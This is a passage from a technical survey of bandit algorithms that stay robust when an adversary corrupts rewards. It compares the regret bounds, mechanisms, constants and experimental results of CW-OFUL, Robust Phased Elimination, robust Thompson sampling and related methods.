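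The $\sqrt C$ term in Zhao and Tan's bound is consistent with the lower bound of order $C$ because they treat corruption as a change in θ, so their regret counts the altered rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain a similar apparent conflict for EXP3, whose regret in uncorrupted rounds may be linear, though gains in corrupted rounds can offset it when altered rewards count. Converting Zhao and Tan's bound to true rewards adds at most $2C$, so the regret remains of order $\log T$ for a logarithmic corruption budget. Their adversary is weak because it must choose the change in θ before the learner draws an arm.

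Zhao and Tan also prove that corruption can be costly when honest learning is easy. They construct problems in which $c^*$ stays bounded while the smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$ can be as small as one likes. For large enough $C$ and $T$, every algorithm then has regret of at least order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{C/\Delta_{\min}}\right\}$$

on some corrupted problem. An adversary can hide a gap of $\Delta_{\min}$ for about $C/\Delta_{\min}$ rounds, so the same budget lasts longer when the gap is small.

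## What changes in the algorithms that survive corruption

If LinUCB and LinTS fail because a few corrupted rewards make them stop trying the best arm, then changes that keep them trying it should restore sub-linear regret. Enlarging the confidence radius to account for a known corruption budget does restore it, but requires much more exploration. Other changes keep the algorithms trying the best arm in different ways, and each has its own drawback when rewards are uncorrupted.

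### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He and colleagues change one thing in LinUCB. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), gives each observation a weight $\omega_s$ between 0 and 1. In each round it works as follows:

1. It fits a weighted ridge regression to the past rewards:

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\omega_s x_sx_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}\omega_s x_sy_s .$$

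2. It picks the arm with the highest index, exactly as LinUCB does.
3. It gives the new observation the weight

$$\omega_t=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}}\right\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

CW-OFUL gives less weight to observations from rarely explored directions, where the width is large, and full weight to those from well-explored directions, where it is small. The weight does not depend on the reward, so the algorithm does not distinguish corrupted rewards from uncorrupted ones.

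The weights cap the bias. An arm's width can only shrink after the round in which the algorithm chose it, and the weight times the width in that round is at most $\alpha$. Therefore

$$\|b_t\|_{V_t}\le\sum_{s<t}|c_s|\,\omega_s\|x_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\alpha C .$$

For ordinary LinUCB, the corresponding bound was $C/\sqrt\lambda$. He et al. set $\alpha=(\sigma\sqrt d+\sqrt\lambda)/C$ and add $\alpha C=\sigma\sqrt d+\sqrt\lambda$ to the radius. This restores optimism and at most doubles the radius, however large $C$ is.

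The regret proof then splits the rounds into two groups. In rounds with full weight, the elliptical potential lemma applies as before, and these rounds contribute order $d\sqrt T$. In the other rounds $\omega_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}=\alpha$, so the width equals $\omega_t\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}/\alpha$. The lemma limits the sum of the weighted squared widths to order $d$, up to logarithms, so the widths in these rounds sum to order $d/\alpha$. Multiplying by a radius of order $\sqrt d$ gives $dC$, and the total is of order

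$$d\sqrt T+dC .$$

In the example with means of 0.9 and 0.8, 50,000 rounds and a corruption of 15.3, $\alpha$ is about 0.11 and the radius rises from 3.3 to 5.0. These and the later figures for the example were calculated for this report and again use expected values. The better arm's first reward has a weight of 0.11, and its first seventeen together count as much as 2.7 ordinary ones. After seventeen zeros the arm's index is about 2.6, compared with 0.798 under ordinary UCB, so CW-OFUL keeps trying it. CW-OFUL's regret is about 170 with or without the attack, compared with 82 for UCB on uncorrupted rewards and 290 for the algorithm with the radius enlarged by $\sqrt C$.

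He and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order $d^2/\Delta+dC$, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed gap $\Delta$, even if the arms change in every round.

### Setting the algorithm to tolerate √T

If $C$ is unknown, the designer uses a guess $\bar C$ in the formula for $\alpha$. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ gives the earlier guarantee, which covers every budget up to $\sqrt T$.

This choice adds a lot of regret on easy problems. In the example, $\sqrt T$ is 224 and the first reward from each arm has a weight of less than 0.01. An arm needs about 34,000 tries before its rewards get full weight. CW-OFUL then chooses the worse arm about 9,600 times, for a regret of 960, even if no rewards are corrupted.

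A smaller guess, $\bar C=\log^2T$, is enough against the attacks that started this literature. The gap-dependent bound stays polylogarithmic, and for large $T$ the algorithm tolerates any corruption budget of order $\log T$, even if the constant is unknown.

### Robust Phased Elimination

Robust Phased Elimination, by Bogunovic and colleagues, permanently discards arms, so it has to be sure before it does so. It works on a fixed, finite set of arms, in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch it computes an experimental design, which is a division of the coming tries that keeps the largest width among the remaining arms small. It gives every arm in the design a minimum number of tries, and estimates $\theta$ from the averages of that epoch alone. It then discards an arm if its predicted reward is below the leader's by more than

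$$2\sqrt{\frac{4d}{m_h}\log\frac1\delta}+\frac{2\hat C_h}{\nu m_h}\sqrt{4d(1+\nu m_0)} .$$

Here $m_h$ sets the length of epoch $h$, $\nu m_h$ is the minimum number of tries, and $\hat C_h$ is the algorithm's corruption budget. The first term accounts for noise, and the second protects the best arm from corruption, because a corruption of $C$ spread over at least $\nu m_h$ tries can shift an average by at most $C/(\nu m_h)$.

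If the learner knows $C$, it sets $\hat C_h=C$, and with high probability it never discards the best arm. With $k$ arms, its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log k}+d^{3/2}C\log T$.

If $C$ is unknown, $\hat C_h$ starts high and halves with each epoch. It may eventually fall below $C$, and an adversary can then make the algorithm discard the best arm. By then the epochs are longer than about $T/C$ rounds, ignoring factors of $d$, so corruption of $C$ can hide a difference of at most about $C^2/T$ between the best arm and the best one left. Over $T$ rounds this adds about $C^2$ to the regret, which is the extra term in the bound for unknown $C$. Regret can therefore stay sub-linear even if the best arm is discarded, as long as a nearly equal arm survives.

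The caution increases regret at ordinary horizons. With $\delta=0.01$ and the published constants, which assume a noise scale of 1, the algorithm would discard the worse arm in the example after about 36,000 rounds if it allowed for no corruption. Allowing for corruption of 15.3 delays this to about 577,000 rounds. With that allowance, it would split 50,000 rounds equally between the arms and incur a regret of 2,500, even if no rewards were corrupted.

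### Epochs that let early corruption fade

Li, Lou and Shan's algorithm, Support Basis Exploration, never discards an action. It fits an ellipsoid inside the polytope of available actions and uses the ellipsoid's $d$ perpendicular axes as test directions. In each epoch, it explores a random axis with some probability and otherwise plays the action that looked best in the previous epoch. Each new estimate uses only rewards from the current epoch.

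Against a weak adversary, random exploration dilutes corruption as in BARBAR, on which the algorithm builds. Old estimates still matter a little, because the estimated gap determines how much the algorithm explores in the next epoch. In the proof, the influence of past corruption on this gap falls by a factor of eight per epoch, while the epochs grow about fourfold. The loss that past corruption can cause therefore roughly halves each epoch, and the total over all epochs stays proportional to the original corruption.

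Separating exploration from exploitation increases the algorithm's regret even without corruption. An exploratory round can add as much regret as the largest difference in expected reward between actions, so the corruption-free regret bound contains $1/\Delta^2$ where OFUL's contains $1/\Delta$. The constants are also very large. With $d=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the first epoch alone lasts nearly 50 million rounds.

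### Restarting and guessing the budget

RobustBandit, by Ding and colleagues, restarts LinUCB and erases its data after every epoch of $H$ rounds, with $H$ of order $d\sqrt T$. At each restart, an upper layer running EXP3 picks an assumed budget $C'$ from 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and LinUCB uses the radius $\beta_t+\gamma_tC'$ for that epoch. EXP3 treats the assumed budgets as arms and the total reward of an epoch as the payoff.

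Restarting alone would keep regret sublinear against a logarithmic corruption budget, at least in problems like the two-arm example. The adversary has to make LinUCB abandon the best arm again in every epoch, which takes order $\log T$ corruption each time. With about $\sqrt T$ epochs of $\sqrt T$ rounds, the adversary can therefore spoil only a bounded number of epochs, and regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. In the example, Ding and colleagues' formula gives epochs of about 4,100 rounds. UCB with these restarts has a regret of about 550 on uncorrupted rewards, because it has to relearn which arm is worse in each epoch. An attack of size 15.3 spoils one epoch and raises the regret to about 900, compared with 5,000 without restarts.

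The upper layer is there to handle larger budgets, and its guarantee is weaker than CW-OFUL's. The regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}C\,T^{1/4},$$

which becomes linear once $C$ reaches about $T^{1/4}$. With honest rewards it is still of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. In a run of 50,000 rounds, EXP3 also has too little time to learn. It has 13 epochs in which to compare 18 assumed budgets, and the exploration rate printed in the algorithm makes it choose among them uniformly at random. Most of them are far too large, and honest regret would exceed 2,000. However, RobustBandit also tolerates altered features, which the other repairs here do not cover.

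### Correcting the posterior

A Bayesian learner that treats false rewards as real computes the wrong posterior, and it cannot compute the right one without knowing which rewards are false. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) replaces the posterior with a pseudo-posterior that a strong adversary can shift only slightly. A later version, *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*, appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

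For unrelated arms, the pseudo-posterior assumes the worst about every arm's past. If arm $i$ has had $n_i$ tries, the algorithm draws its value from

$$\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\mu_i+\frac{\bar C}{n_i+1},\ \frac1{n_i+1}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the sum of its observed rewards divided by $n_i+1$. The added term is as large as the greatest reduction that a budget of $\bar C$ could have caused. In the example with $\bar C=15.3$, the better arm still has more than an even chance of selection after seventeen zeros, compared with about 1 in 2,000 under ordinary Thompson sampling.

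The regret bound for $K$ arms is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}+K\bar C$. For an unknown corruption budget, Xu, Wang and Singh set $\bar C=\sqrt{T\log K/K}$, the largest value that does not increase the order of the bound. The correction adds little regret because it shrinks like $1/n_i$, faster than a confidence margin. With uncorrupted rewards, it adds roughly 30 to the regret in the example if $\bar C=15.3$, and roughly 200 if $\bar C=132$, the value for an unknown budget. The proof gives no useful guarantee at such horizons, since one of its constants is $72(e^{64}+4)$, or about $4.5\times10^{29}$. Xu, Wang and Singh acknowledge that the constant is large and use simulations to argue that regret is much lower in practice.

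The robust version of linear Thompson sampling takes its weights from CW-OFUL and draws the parameter from $\mathcal N(\hat\theta_t,v_t^2V_t^{-1})$, with Agrawal and Goyal's inflated variance. With a weight threshold of $\sqrt d/C$, the bias is at most $\sqrt d$, which is small compared with $v_t$, so the best arm keeps a constant chance of an optimistic draw. In the example, the adversary can lower the guaranteed chance only from 0.32 to 0.27. When the budget $C$ is known, regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$, and both terms are larger than CW-OFUL's by a factor of $\sqrt d$. When the budget is unknown, a threshold of $\sqrt d/\sqrt T$ again protects against budgets up to $\sqrt T$.

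Without corruption, this learner has two disadvantages. It gives less weight to its early data, and it explores as much as LinTS with the theoretical variance, which was already slow to settle on the better arm.

### Keeping every arm's probability above a floor

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar repair in order to get valid confidence intervals for the mean of every arm, including the bad ones. A bandit algorithm that rarely chooses an arm collects too little data on it for this. The paper's regularised EXP3, which applies to unrelated arms, adds a penalty that rises steeply as any arm's probability approaches zero, and also sets a minimum probability for every arm.

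If the corruption is at most $KT^b$ with $b$ below ½, the algorithms set the floor on each arm's selection probability to $T^{b-1/2}/\sqrt K$. Every arm then gets at least about $T^{1/2+b}/\sqrt K$ tries. Corruption of order $T^b$ shifts an average over that many rewards by much less than the noise does, so the confidence intervals remain valid as $T$ grows. An operator could use them to notice that a rarely chosen arm is better than the favourite, which was impossible from the log of an abandoned arm.

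The regret bound is of order $KT^{1/2+b}$ up to logarithms, and much of this loss occurs without any attack. In the example, the floor is 2.4% for a budget of 15.3, but the penalty keeps the worse arm's share at about 19%, for a regret of about 930. The designer also needs to know $b$. Halder and colleagues prove that no algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ satisfies the stability condition that their intervals require, so some extra regret is unavoidable.

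### Corruption together with heavy-tailed noise

All the guarantees for linear bandits above assume that uncorrupted rewards rarely contain extreme noise. A single uncorrupted reward with extreme noise can do as much damage as a corrupted one. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) assumes only that the noise has a finite moment of some order $p$ between 1 and 2, so its variance may be infinite.

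Their algorithm, CR-Hvt-UCB, fits $\theta$ with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones. This limits the pull of any extreme reward. Before applying the loss, the algorithm divides each error by a scale that increases with $C$ and with the arm's width. The resulting weights are of the same order as CW-OFUL's, so the best arm keeps its protection against early false rewards. If the noise has a constant moment bound, regret is of order

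$$d\,T^{1/p}+d\,T^{1/p-1/2}\max\{1,C\}.$$

For $p=2$ this is CW-OFUL's bound. For $p=1.4$ the first term is about $T^{0.71}$, and heavy tails multiply the regret due to corruption by $T^{0.21}$. If $C$ is unknown, an upper bound $\bar C$ replaces it, and the regret bound includes $\bar C$ even when no rewards are corrupted.

The table compares the proved guarantees, omitting logarithmic factors; $k$ and $K$ both denote the number of arms. Where the learner has to know $C$ or an upper limit on it, the bound does not shrink if the adversary corrupts the rewards by less than that amount.

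| Algorithm | Adversary | Does the learner know $C$? | Arms | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL | strong | yes | any set, may change | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |
| CW-OFUL with $\bar C=\sqrt T$ | strong | no | any set, may change | $d\sqrt T$ if $C\le\sqrt T$ |
| Robust Phased Elimination | strong | yes | fixed and finite | $\sqrt{dT\log k}+d^{3/2}C$ |
| Robust Phased Elimination | strong | no | fixed and finite | $\sqrt{dT\log k}+d^{3/2}C+C^2$, for $C$ up to about $\sqrt T/d$ |
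| Support Basis Exploration | weak | no | fixed polytope | $d^2C/\Delta+d^5/\Delta^2$ |
| RobustBandit | strong | no | any set, may change | $\sqrt d(C+1)T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$ |
| Robust Thompson sampling | strong | upper limit $\bar C$ | unrelated | $\sqrt{KT}+K\bar C$ |
| Robust LinTS | strong | yes | finite, may change | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ |
| Robust LinTS | strong | no | finite, may change | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ if $C\le\sqrt T$ |
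| CR-Hvt-UCB | strong | yes, or upper limit | any set, may change | $dT^{1/p}+dT^{1/p-1/2}\max\{1,C\}$ |
| Regularised EXP3 | pays for the largest change to any arm | upper limit $KT^b$ | unrelated | $KT^{1/2+b}$ |

### Robust and classic algorithms side by side

Xu, Wang and Singh compared LinUCB, LinTS, CW-OFUL and their robust LinTS on a problem with 5 arms, 5 features and 5,000 rounds. The adversary had a budget of 200 and used either Garcelon and colleagues' attack or one that uses the true means. The regret of LinUCB and LinTS rose rapidly throughout the run, while that of robust LinTS levelled off after an early phase. When the budget $C$ was varied, robust LinTS did slightly worse than CW-OFUL if both were given $C$, and much better if neither was, especially for large $C$. For an unknown $C$, the theory covers budgets only up to about $\sqrt{5000}\approx71$, well below 200, so the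 bounds do not explain this last result.

Ding and colleagues tested RobustBandit on simulated data and on ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, using a million rounds, 20 arms, 10 features and a corruption budget of 100. It had lower regret than LinUCB, LinTS and a greedy rule under both attacks they tried. Its theorem gives no useful bound here, since $T^{1/4}$ is only about 32, less than the budget. A variant that never restarts and picks a new assumed budget in every round had even lower regret, although it has no regret proof. It probably works by forcing exploration. When the upper layer picks a large budget, the margin dominates the index, and LinUCB tries an arm it has rarely chosen.

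In Bogunovic and colleagues' main experiment, with 50 fixed arms, 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 150, LinUCB, Thompson sampling and Robust Phased Elimination had similar average regret. But in the worst two of ten runs, regret was visibly linear for LinUCB and Thompson sampling, while it levelled off for Robust Phased Elimination. Abandoning the best arm would produce this pattern, since an attack either keeps that arm out for the rest of the run or soon loses its effect.

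Ding and colleagues kept the same 20 films for a whole run of their MovieLens experiment. Bogunovic and colleagues instead drew 30 new films from 1,682 in every round of theirs, and LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule all recovered from the attacks without modification. This fits the argument that varied arms keep correcting the estimate, although the two experiments also differ in length and in how they construct $\theta$. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still cause linear regret.

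Tani and Futami tested their algorithm, CR-Hvt-UCB, over 5,000 rounds against GAdaOFUL, an earlier method for corruption and heavy tails that assumes finite variance. With finite variance, the two had similar regret, but CR-Hvt-UCB ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret was nearly linear even without corruption, while CR-Hvt-UCB's was sublinear with corruption budgets of 0 and 100. The theorem does not explain this result, because its confidence radius would be about 31,000 with finite variance and larger with infinite variance.

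None of these experiments uses a budget close to $\log T$, which lies between 8 and 14 at these horizons. Most of the attacks also come from work on standard algorithms, so they may be poor tests of the robust ones. Bogunovic and colleagues did adapt their attack to Robust Phased Elimination. An early attack would be wasted on that algorithm, so they waited until the first epoch in which its allowance $\hat C_h$ had fallen below the attack budget.
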